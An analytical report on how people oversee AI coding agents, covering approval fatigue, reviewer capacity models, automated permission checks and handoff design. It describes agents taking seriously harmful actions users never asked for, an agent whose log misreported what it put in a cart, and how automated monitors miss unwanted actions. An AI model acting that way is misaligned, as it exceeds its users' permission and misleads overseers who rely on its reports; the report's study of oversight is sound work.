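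Wolfe and colleagues were the first researchers in visual cognition to study how the rarity of targets affects searching, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. Training does not remove the effect, which also appears among radiologists and airport security officers. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

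Part of the reason is that people stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects in each image and answered "nothing there" faster when targets were rare. Similarly, the engineer might open three field definitions where she once opened thirty.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slower responses and two people searching together. The only one that helped was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but this also caused more false alarms. Larger rewards for finding rare targets help too, though *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rarity affected performance more than reward did. Early experience may also matter. In several vigilance studies, people who first practised with frequent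 signals later detected more than those who started with rare ones, even when signals became rare for everyone.

A more reliable agent can therefore make its reviewers less reliable, but fewer errors get through overall. If screeners miss 10% of targets when half of 1,000 bags contain one, they miss 50 of 500. If only 1% of the bags contain a target and the miss rate rises to 40%, they miss four of ten and catch the other six.

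The billing migration averages one fault every 20 hours, so more than a fifth of its five-hour handoffs contain at least one. Expecting to find nothing should therefore do less damage there than when reviewers check single commands, where hundreds of harmless ones may pass before a dangerous one appears.

### Getting used to the prompt

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. People whose smoke alarm goes off whenever somebody makes toast soon stop checking for a fire.

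For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users accepted 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show that people aren't reading the prompts.

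Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. Some of these users may have judged the risk carefully, but few people would bother to switch off a warning they still found informative.

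*Habituation at the Gate* found that reviewers of agents' code became more likely to approve it over time. Habit could also explain this change, but so could justified trust, if the reviewers had learned which agents did good work.

### When skimming makes sense

A reviewer who skims may simply be saving time. Reading pays for itself only if

chance of a fault × harm if it gets through × gain in detection > reading time

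The harm is in hours of work needed to put things right. The gain in detection is how much more likely a careful reader is to catch the fault than someone who glances at it. If one command in 1,000 is faulty, a faulty one does ten hours of harm and reading raises the chance of catching it by 0.5, then reading is worth

0.001 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.005 hours

or 18 seconds. An engineer who spent a minute on each of 1,000 such commands would use nearly 17 hours to save five.

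The answer depends heavily on the inputs, as these illustrative cases show:

| What she is asked to approve | Faults per item | Harm of a missed fault | Gain in detection | Reading is worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A routine command | 1 in 1,000 | 10 hours | 0.5 | 18 seconds |
| The same command from a better agent | 1 in 10,000 | 10 hours | 0.5 | 1.8 seconds |
| A command that could delete live records | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 hours | 0.5 | 30 minutes |
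| A five-hour billing handoff | 1 in 4 | 4 hours | 0.5 | 30 minutes |

The four hours in the last row come from the earlier assumptions. Each further episode built on a fault adds two hours to the engineer's work, and a fault she misses lasts two more episodes on average if each later review catches half of the faults present. Her half-hour review therefore only just saves her as much time as it takes. If the agent made a quarter as many faults, reading would save her 7.5 minutes, and an engineer who cared only about her own time would be right to skim.

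An engineer who bears little of the harm to customers will read less than the company would want, even if she calculates perfectly. She also has to estimate the chance of a fault from the faults that come to light, and fewer will come to light if she stops reading. She may then go on believing for months that the agent is more reliable than it is.

The calculation also doesn't justify every quick approval. A glance is often enough to tell a routine command from one that could delete live records, and the second deserves much more than 18 seconds. In Skitka's experiment, students could check a gauge in a moment, yet they followed most of the wrong instructions. Checking took some attention away from the joystick they were also using, but it is hard to believe that avoiding this was worth so many errors.

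### One dangerous command among the prompts

In its August post, Anthropic reports a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous permission prompt. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers used Claude Code in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so an approval could do no damage.

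Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command, with a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automated check that Anthropic was promoting as a replacement for most prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

Vigilance research and habituation would both predict the drop from 17% to 5%. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the command's position at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more of those who clicked through fastest. About 83% of testers approved the command even when it came early, so fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the failures, though some testers may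 have brought a habit of approving from earlier work.

Anthropic also does not report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts. Claude Code's ordinary users reject 3% of all action prompts. If the testers rejected harmless prompts at that rate, their 5% rejection rate late in a session would be only two percentage points higher. Some of the 143 rejections might then have had little to do with the danger.

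Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish the result. The post announced that the automated check would become the default on several of the company's plans from 14 August, and the study supported that decision. The commercial interest is not evidence that the numbers are wrong, but Anthropic chose the dangerous commands, the comparison and the measures to report.

The artificial project probably made the testers less careful than they would have been at work. They had no database to lose, and by the calculation above, a reviewer has no reason to read if a missed fault won't harm her. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often take more care. Developers working on their own systems might do considerably better than 13.6%, but we can't tell from the study how much better. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to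 live systems.

### From prompts to handoffs

The test concerned per-action prompts, and a handoff comes much less often and contains much more. A tester could see 50 prompts in a single session, while an engineer who reviewed nine handoffs a day would need more than five working days to see that many. Boredom and habit should therefore build up more slowly, and she can take a break between reviews without holding up every command.

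Automation bias may be worse at a handoff than at a prompt, because the reviewer usually starts with the agent's own account of five hours of work instead of the command itself. Checking that account against the files takes much longer than looking at a gauge. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that people who use agents have two roles. The engineer wants the migration finished, but she is also supposed to stop it if something is wrong.

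Anthropic's August post also gives the best evidence that people look harder at larger pieces of work. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of action prompts. They would not reject so many plans if they never read them.

But users may reject a plan that has no fault, either because seeing it makes them realise they want something else or because they want to add a detail they forgot to mention. Plans are also easy to reject, and each contains many things to object to. If a plan contained 16 decisions and users objected to each one as rarely as they reject a single command, they would reject 39% of plans. So the gap between the two rates could arise even if people paid no more attention to each decision in a plan than to a command.

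Anthropic did not plant faults in plans or in finished work, so it did not measure a detection rate for either, and the 0.5 in the billing example is still an assumption. If the engineer caught only 13.6% of the faults at each handoff, the earlier formula would put the best episode length at about 1.4 hours, and the migration would take nearly 17 hours of her time. She would also have to do about 30 reviews instead of eight, each of a smaller piece of work, which would bring her closer to the conditions under which the testers stopped noticing.

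## Sending fewer decisions to people

Thirty short reviews may catch less than eight longer ones if the engineer stops reading partway through. Permission prompts carry the same risk, because judging each harmless command uses up attention she may need for a dangerous one. The billing company might therefore make the migration safer by asking her to make fewer decisions.

### When more review catches less

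Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who judges every request correctly up to a capacity, C, and then gets worse with each further request. The chance that she stops a dangerous action at request number n is

max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

If C is 25, she stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Her chance of stopping one is one half at the 50th request and one in five from the 65th on.

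Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take. Fixed rules and an AI model scored each action for risk. The riskier actions went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. With a capacity of 25, the best setting sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of dangerous actions through, compared with 57% when the reviewer saw everything. With a capacity of 50, the best setting sent 72% and let 22% of dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when the reviewer saw everything.

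This is a simulation, and Turan says the shape of the result follows from the assumed fatigue. The 125 actions were deliberately hard cases, and Turan labelled two thirds of them dangerous, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Unlike real people, the simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers with rest. The testers in Anthropic's study of 1,053 people blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

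In this model, sending fewer requests helps when the ones left out are mostly harmless, because the dangerous ones then reach the reviewer before she tires. Fatigue alone doesn't produce this benefit. A request never affects the ones before it, so an extra request at the end can't reduce the number of dangerous actions caught.

Suppose the billing agent runs 1,000 commands, ten of them dangerous, and software picks out the riskiest for the engineer to review. The middle column below is an assumption about how well the software does this. The last column uses Turan's formula with a capacity of 25, assuming the dangerous commands are spread at random among those she sees.

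| Commands sent to her | Dangerous ones among them | Dangerous ones she stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9 | 5.0 |
| 25 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.0 |

She does best here by reviewing 25 requests, even though four dangerous commands run without her seeing them. If the software ranked requests less accurately, and the top 25 contained only four dangerous commands, she would do better reviewing 100.

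### Sorting by risk and reversibility

Anthropic's automated permission check for Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without approval, because these actions change nothing. It also allows edits inside the project folder, since version control keeps a record that people can review afterwards. It examines all other actions more closely, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

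Few actions may fall into the strictest group. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a sample of 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the engineer would get eight requests per 1,000 commands. But an AI model judged each action separately, without seeing how actions combined, and it couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones.

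Sorting this way misses faults that look harmless. The decision to store two decimals is an edit to a design document inside the project, so it would go into a group that nobody checks.

People also disagree about what is risky. Turan had an AI model play three reviewers with different attitudes, and the pragmatic one called 87 of the 125 actions safe while the cautious one called 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these imitations. The AI model that scored the actions could catch every dangerous one only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones.

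Some reviewers of finished code already triage it informally. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 36% of those who answered the question said they assessed a pull request's risk to decide how much attention to give it. Interviewees had often judged risk by who wrote the code, and read quickly when it came from a colleague whose code usually worked. One said that every pull request now needs the scrutiny he would give an intern's, because he can't tell how closely the author looked at it.

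### Limiting the number of requests

A company can also cap the number of requests each reviewer gets in a day. Requests over the cap then have to wait, go to a second reviewer or go ahead unchecked, and in the last case the cap determines which risks go unreviewed.

It is also hard to know where to set the limit. The best setting in Turan's model depends on the reviewer's capacity, and Turan knows of no study that has measured how people's reliability falls as they review more agent actions. Until there is such a study, a company could start by comparing how its own reviewers perform early and late in the day.

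### An automated check in place of the prompt

Anthropic's check uses an AI model instead of a person to review the actions that remain after sorting. The model checks each action against the user's request and a list of things to block, such as permanently deleting data or sending it outside the company. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to a bad decision. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first blocked.

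| | Harmless actions blocked | Unwanted actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column is based on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' work. The second is based on only 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted, so the true figure for both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for far fewer false alarms. When the check blocks an action, the agent is given the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. False alarms alone would reach the 20-block limit after about 5,000 harmless actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, but after only about 235 at 8.5%, when the user would soon be clicking through prompts again.

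In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission. A careful user has an advantage over the check because she knows what she meant. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably worse than manual approval for people who examine every action, and recommends it for those who had switched the prompts off or for whom careful approval isn't worth the effort.

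From May to June 2026, Anthropic also examined real-world Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It reports that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the automated mode led to more flags for minor issues, its percentage would fall even if the same number of people suffered harm.

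In October 2026, Anthropic announced that the check would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. People can still review the finished work. At Nuro, one of the customers Anthropic describes, the automated check replaces per-action approval while agents work overnight, and engineers review the finished pull requests in the morning.

### Automated first review of finished work

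An AI reviewer can also read the work at a handoff before the engineer does. If it catches 80% of the faults and she catches half of the rest, 10% get through, compared with 50% if she reviews alone. But she may read less carefully once she knows the AI has checked the work. If she then catches only a tenth of what remains, 18% get through. That is still far fewer than 50%, but her review now catches only 2% of all the faults.

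Careful reading also becomes harder to justify. If the AI reviewer removed four fifths of the faults, reading a billing handoff would be worth six minutes of her time instead of the 30 calculated earlier, even though the remaining faults might well be the subtle ones.

The calculation assumes that the engineer and the AI reviewer miss different faults. They may miss the same ones if the AI reviewer's comments guide her attention. An AI reviewer may also miss the same faults as the agent that did the work, especially if both use the same model. For example, if two decimals looked normal to the agent, they will probably look normal to the reviewer too.

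Evidence from public code is discouraging about AI review without people. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests written by coding agents. Developers merged 45.2% of the 281 on which only automated reviewers had commented, 68.4% of the 1,176 on which only people had commented, and between 61% and 68% of those on which both had. They closed 34.9% of the first group without merging, compared with 21.6% of the second.

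The researchers then looked for a cause in the 98 closed pull requests that only automated reviewers had seen. In 60% of these, fewer than a third of the comments concerned serious matters such as crashes, security or design. The researchers concluded that poor comments contributed substantially to abandonment. The evidence doesn't support this, because they never examined the comments on the 127 merged pull requests, which may have been just as poor. They also identified serious comments partly by keywords. And people may not bother to comment on a change they don't want, in which case the lack of human review is a sign that a pull request will fail rather than the cause.

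Merge rate is a poor measure of review quality, since a good reviewer should stop some changes. Chowdhury and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that gives more direct evidence of a problem. In it, developers acted on 60% of comments from people but on between 0.9% and 19.2% of those from automated reviewers. An AI reviewer that finds the rounding fault doesn't help if the engineer has learned to ignore its comments.

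Developers seem to find AI reviewers useful but incomplete. Most of those surveyed by Newman and colleagues thought AI had improved their reviews. But 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 46% said that at least half the time they worried their own review had been insufficient after they relied on AI. Of the other changes to working practice they had tried, the one respondents most often called helpful was expecting authors to check their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else to. These are opinions, and the researchers didn't test whether the practice catches more faults.

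Someone also has to act on what a first reviewer finds. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but the response never fixed it. They studied only failed runs, so their data leave out the warnings that worked. Still, the billing company would be wise to hold the next episode after a serious AI finding until the engineer has dealt with it.

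### How much review a target requires

A company can base the number of reviews on how often the work needs to be right, rather than fixing the number in advance. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how many reviews that takes. The study tested 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave an answer and stated how confident it was. The study accepted answers above a confidence threshold and counted the rest as sent to a person.

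The share of right answers is then

c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is how often those are right, and h is how often people get the reviewed cases right. The researchers chose each system's threshold on half the cases, aiming five percentage points above the target as a safety margin. They then checked on the other half whether the result met the target with enough statistical confidence.

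Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify for a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its answers, and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. If their stated confidence had been worthless, either system would have needed review of nearly half its answers to reach 76% plus the margin. Sonnet 5's confidence was evidently a better guide to its mistakes, a difference that accuracy alone doesn't show. Some systems gave very coarse estimates. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from.

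No clinician reviewed any cases for these results. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, so no amount of review could push a system above 90%. If people do worse, both systems need more review or can't reach the target. People may well do worse, because they review the cases the system flagged as doubtful, which are probably harder than average. The assumption also keeps people at 90% no matter how many cases they get, whereas in Turan's model a heavier load makes them less accurate.

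The billing company would struggle to use this method on a single migration, which has only eight handoffs rather than hundreds of similar cases with known answers. The agent would also probably have been confident about its two-decimal design. The method suits repetitive work, such as checking thousands of invoices.

### Letting the user interrupt

People can also watch an agent and step in when they see a problem, without approving anything in advance. Anthropic's February study suggests that Claude Code's users move toward this as they gain experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts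 working to when it stops.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise: new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and intervene when something needs correcting. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* saw less of a change, and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The interruption rate nearly doubles, but it rises by only about four turns in every hundred.

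Neither reading shows that the work became safer. Users who see prompts can reject a bad command, while users who have turned prompts off have to interrupt the agent to stop one, so some of the extra interruptions may just replace rejections. In a sample of interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and 17% of the interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people with 750 sessions also liked the product enough to stay, and they may have been different from the start.

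Interrupting an agent works only while someone is watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only about one in a thousand lasted longer than around 45 minutes, but few people would watch a billing agent for five hours. Interrupting also can't recall an email the agent has just sent.

The agent can also interrupt itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. In about a third of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches. This saves the engineer from watching, but it works only when the agent recognizes that there is something to ask, and an agent that assumes two decimals are enough won't ask about them.

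### Whether people should review code at all

If automated review keeps improving, a company might ask why it needs the engineer at the handoff. Newman and colleagues describe an open dispute over whether human review is still needed. The researcher Martin Monperrus argues in a 2026 paper that coding agents supersede human inspection, and he declares "the end of code review". OpenAI and the software company StrongDM have built systems that develop software with little or no human involvement, and StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

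By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, which publishes advice on software security, and from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require a person to review every pull request. The reasons given are security and the need for somebody to be responsible. Other researchers would keep people involved but use AI to strengthen their judgement, or change the process so that reviewers have to engage with the work.

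The case for ending human review is strongest where that review has already become a formality. At the company He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment, and quality did not visibly collapse as human review declined. If a reviewer adds only a day's delay, the company loses little by removing her. Automated reviewers also don't tire, and a company can run more of them as its agents produce more.

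But weak human review can be a reason to improve it, especially if automated review misses problems that a person would catch. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written change that fixed its intended problem but would have broken how people view their mail almost all the time. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. Passing tests can't show whether a change is wanted, and 56% of respondents said they now spend more effort checking that pull requests address the right problem. In the billing migration, for example, somebody has to know that customers pay in fractions of a cent.

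Much of the disagreement is about what review is for. If it is only for finding faults, measurements can in principle show whether people or machines do it better, and the answer may differ between a colour change on a web page and a billing system. So far nobody in this dispute has produced a good comparison of the faults each misses in finished work. But some developers also review code to understand the product they maintain. One interviewee hesitated to let his review agent run by itself because reviewing was his main way of knowing what was happening in the product.

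Responsibility is harder to measure. Even an automated reviewer that found every fault couldn't apologise to a customer or lose its job, so a company may still want a named person to answer for each merge. She wouldn't have to read every line. The company could, for example, let her decide which parts to check. But making her responsible for the billing design doesn't help her notice the missing decimals, and it is unfair to blame her for them if she had neither the time nor the information to find them.

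## What a reviewer needs to be shown

An agent can easily give the engineer a record of every command it ran, but people who get such records still miss errors. A better-organised record can make them more confident without making them more accurate.

### Three studies of people checking an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's interface lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots.

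In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. The agent had to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, collect tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and work out what a family of four would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Among the attempts that finished, person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections and ten of twelve aquarium calculations. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the log, which recorded three items going into the cart, but the cart held only two.

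In the most common error on the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it instead. This happened in six attempts. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes cause errors, so the failure rates are weak evidence about agents in general. But the results show that people can miss an error even when it is in plain view in a complete log.

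For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a "specification". The specification listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and the assumptions behind the answer. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Summary | Right verdicts on wrong answers | Right verdicts on all answers | Average time |
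|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links | 52% | 63% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different questions, so easier questions may explain some of the gap. The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price.

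In the third study, the researchers added the requirements and assumptions to the full log and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
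| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is two verdicts out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the two extra right verdicts came from rejecting fewer correct answers. So the new interface helped people find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them. Even the gain in speed is uncertain with so few participants, because its 95% confidence interval includes no effect. The interval for the rise in participants' confidence barely excludes no effect.

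The ticks may explain some of the extra confidence, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest. The researchers placed the ticks according to the agent's own account of its work. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement.

### Confident and wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people overseeing a coding agent. All had at least basic skill in Python. Each used the agent to write six short functions. Two were correct, two contained a fault that made the supplied tests fail, and two contained a silent defect, which the tests did not reveal. Participants could submit a function only after it passed the tests. They could also read the code, run their own examples or question the agent, and the instructions warned them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

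They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the function at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

The researchers then worked out how far the checking got in each case:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
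| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these steps. The largest drop between steps was 25 cases, in which participants did some checking but didn't check a relevant risk. Many participants only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code. They were willing to check but didn't know what to look for, and a reviewer can get help with that.

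In one task, a billing function had to total a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect. Only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged two classes in the same room when one started just as the other ended. Average confidence was similar for both tasks, at 4.5 and 4.1.

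The overall success rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, so the billing company couldn't use it as its engineer's detection rate. The exercises were also short and had no real consequences, and one participant admitted to trying less hard for that reason. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

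After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed. They then fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They did extra checking about as often as before, but aimed it better and were more likely to recognise a defect when they saw it. Practice may account for some of this improvement.

### What goes into a handoff package

The handoff package is everything the reviewer gets at a checkpoint. The errors that people missed in these studies, and those described in earlier sections, suggest seven parts:

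| Part | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| The request as the agent understood it | Good work on the wrong task |
| Assumptions | A guess that the reviewer would have made differently |
| Changes since the last approval | A change nobody asked for, or one that undoes an earlier decision |
| Evidence for each claim | A claim that the work itself does not support |
| Checks not run | A requirement that no passing test covers |
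| Effects that rejection cannot undo | Damage that remains after a rejection |
| The decision needed | Approval of something the reviewer did not know she was deciding |

The request shown to the reviewer needs to be up to date. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, several people changed what they wanted after seeing partial results. An engineer who has given new instructions since the work began should be able to see whether the agent has taken them into account.

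Reviewers need to see the agent's assumptions because people can't specify everything in advance. The agent usually assumed that the family lived outside Washington State when it looked at the aquarium, but for a children's museum it assumed that visitors lived in the state. It seems to have taken the easier path each time, since the aquarium's website made visitors tick a box to claim residency, while the museum showed all its prices on one page. Only two of the 12 participants noticed the residency assumption for the aquarium. In the later studies, people praised the lists of assumptions, and two became suspicious when a list was very short or empty.

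But an agent can list only what it recognises as an assumption, which may not include the two decimals. Showing the changes since the last approval can help, because software can find them by comparing files. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present it as one diff, a display of the differences between two versions, so that people can judge related actions together. The comparison should start from the exact version the engineer last approved.

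The best evidence to show a reviewer is the actual result of the agent's work. Looking at the cart, for example, would have shown that the pizza log was false. But some participants accepted wrong answers because they saw evidence for every criterion they could think of, so the evidence needs to come with a list of what it does not settle.

One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case. The function failed when the participant tried mixed case. A line about untested requirements would have given everyone the same hint. The package should also distinguish requirements the agent found unmet from those it couldn't settle. A participant in the summary study preferred the specification because the other formats gave an impression of confidence even when the agent had not found the information.

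An engineer also needs to know which effects of the agent's work will remain if she rejects it. Public descriptions of agent systems rarely cover this. Of the 63 sources Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described the records agents leave, but only two clearly described how to recover from a wrong action.

The package ends with a question to the reviewer, and "Approve?" is a poor choice. Participants who had to allow or refuse an action in Magentic-UI wanted to propose an alternative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest offering several options at important decisions, or asking which assumption the approval depends on. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which is a reason to put the recommendation at the end. Reviewers may not welcome the extra effort, as Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people like systems less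 if they discourage overreliance.

Neither Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues nor Dissanayake and colleagues tested a package with all seven parts, and a longer package could easily make things worse. Several people found even the improved interface overwhelming and hard to learn. Most parts can be a line or two. The engineer should see the unverified requirements and the most important assumptions first, as one participant proposed.

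### How much to show at once

In the earlier example, the engineer spends 15 minutes reading each five-hour handoff. If the billing database has 600 fields, she has 1.5 seconds for each one. If a script picks out the 12 fields whose type or precision has changed, she has 75 seconds for each.

Research on code review also supports smaller pieces, though indirectly. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) summarises several earlier studies. In 2015, Bosu and colleagues found that the share of useful review comments on human-written changes fell as a change touched more files. Ehsani and colleagues and Destefanis and colleagues both found in 2026 that developers merged larger pull requests by agents less often.

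Merge rates can't show whether reviewers found more faults in large changes or gave up on reading them, and the share of comments that are useful doesn't measure the share of faults found. To measure how size affects detection, researchers would have to place known faults in changes of different sizes. Without such data, a fixed limit on the number of lines in a change would be arbitrary.

Some changes by agents are very large. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) compared 1,454 pull requests by agents with the same number by people, matched by repository, date and approximate size. The median was 84 lines for agents and 65 for people, but the means were 1,259 and 466, so a few very large changes pulled up the agents' average. Lines are only a rough guide to the scope of a change, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) suggests also counting files and commits (the saved steps that make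 up a pull request). The two-decimal fault might take up a single line of a long design.

Showing only what changed can also hide a fault. Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named existing code or files outside the change. The true share is probably higher, since the method misses many such references. In one example, an agent changed documentation, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent hadn't touched. Reviewers of people's pull requests did much the same. Such comments were more common in larger repositories, at least up to a medium size.

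The billing engineer could look at the 12 changed fields and see nothing wrong with two decimals, because the fractional prices are in a price list that the agent never edited. The package should therefore link each changed field to the programs and records that depend on it.

### Whether each piece of work has a matching check

A passing test is evidence against a fault only if that fault could have made the test fail. Dautovi and Wu built their tool, VeeReview, around this idea, which they took from the V-Model, an engineering scheme that pairs each level of design with a level of testing. For example, a change to a function needs a test of that function, while a change to the connection between two programs needs a test of the two together.

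They call a pair "build-only" if the pull request contains the work but no matching check. They expected this to be more common in agents' pull requests, but their tool reported the opposite:

| Work and its matching check | Build-only, agents | Build-only, people |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and acceptance evidence | 64.8% | 74.0% |
| System design and system test | 56.8% | 70.1% |
| Connections between parts and integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% |
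| Single module and unit test | 42.3% | 48.4% |

These results don't show that agents verify their work better. A language model judged the first three pairs, and agents' pull requests contained more of the things such a model looks for. 29.7% of them linked to a described issue, compared with 11.6% of people's, and more of them included tests. The fourth pair was judged by a fixed rule based only on the files. When Dautovi and Wu adjusted for issue links, tests and size, they no longer found a clear difference between agents and people in how often the fourth pair had a matching check. The differences on the other three shrank but remained. They conclude that the model's judgement partly reflects how a pull request is presented.

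The tool also failed a test that the researchers had set in advance. It had to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time on every pair, but on a set of 25 pull requests its agreement ranged from 4% to 60%. The two people who labelled the set hardly agreed with each other either, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement came from the tool's errors. The percentages in the table are therefore not reliable estimates of how much work goes unchecked.

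Asking about the pairing is still useful at a handoff, but a company should be careful about letting a model answer. In 21 of the 77 cases where VeeReview's model wrote that no test had been added, the change did contain a test file, which a simple script would have found. But a script can't easily tell whether the test covers the fault that matters. VeeReview's fixed rule sometimes accepted an existing test because its filename resembled the changed code's filename. The engineer still has to ask whether any test of the billing design uses a price with a fraction of a cent.

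### Evidence that the agent did not write

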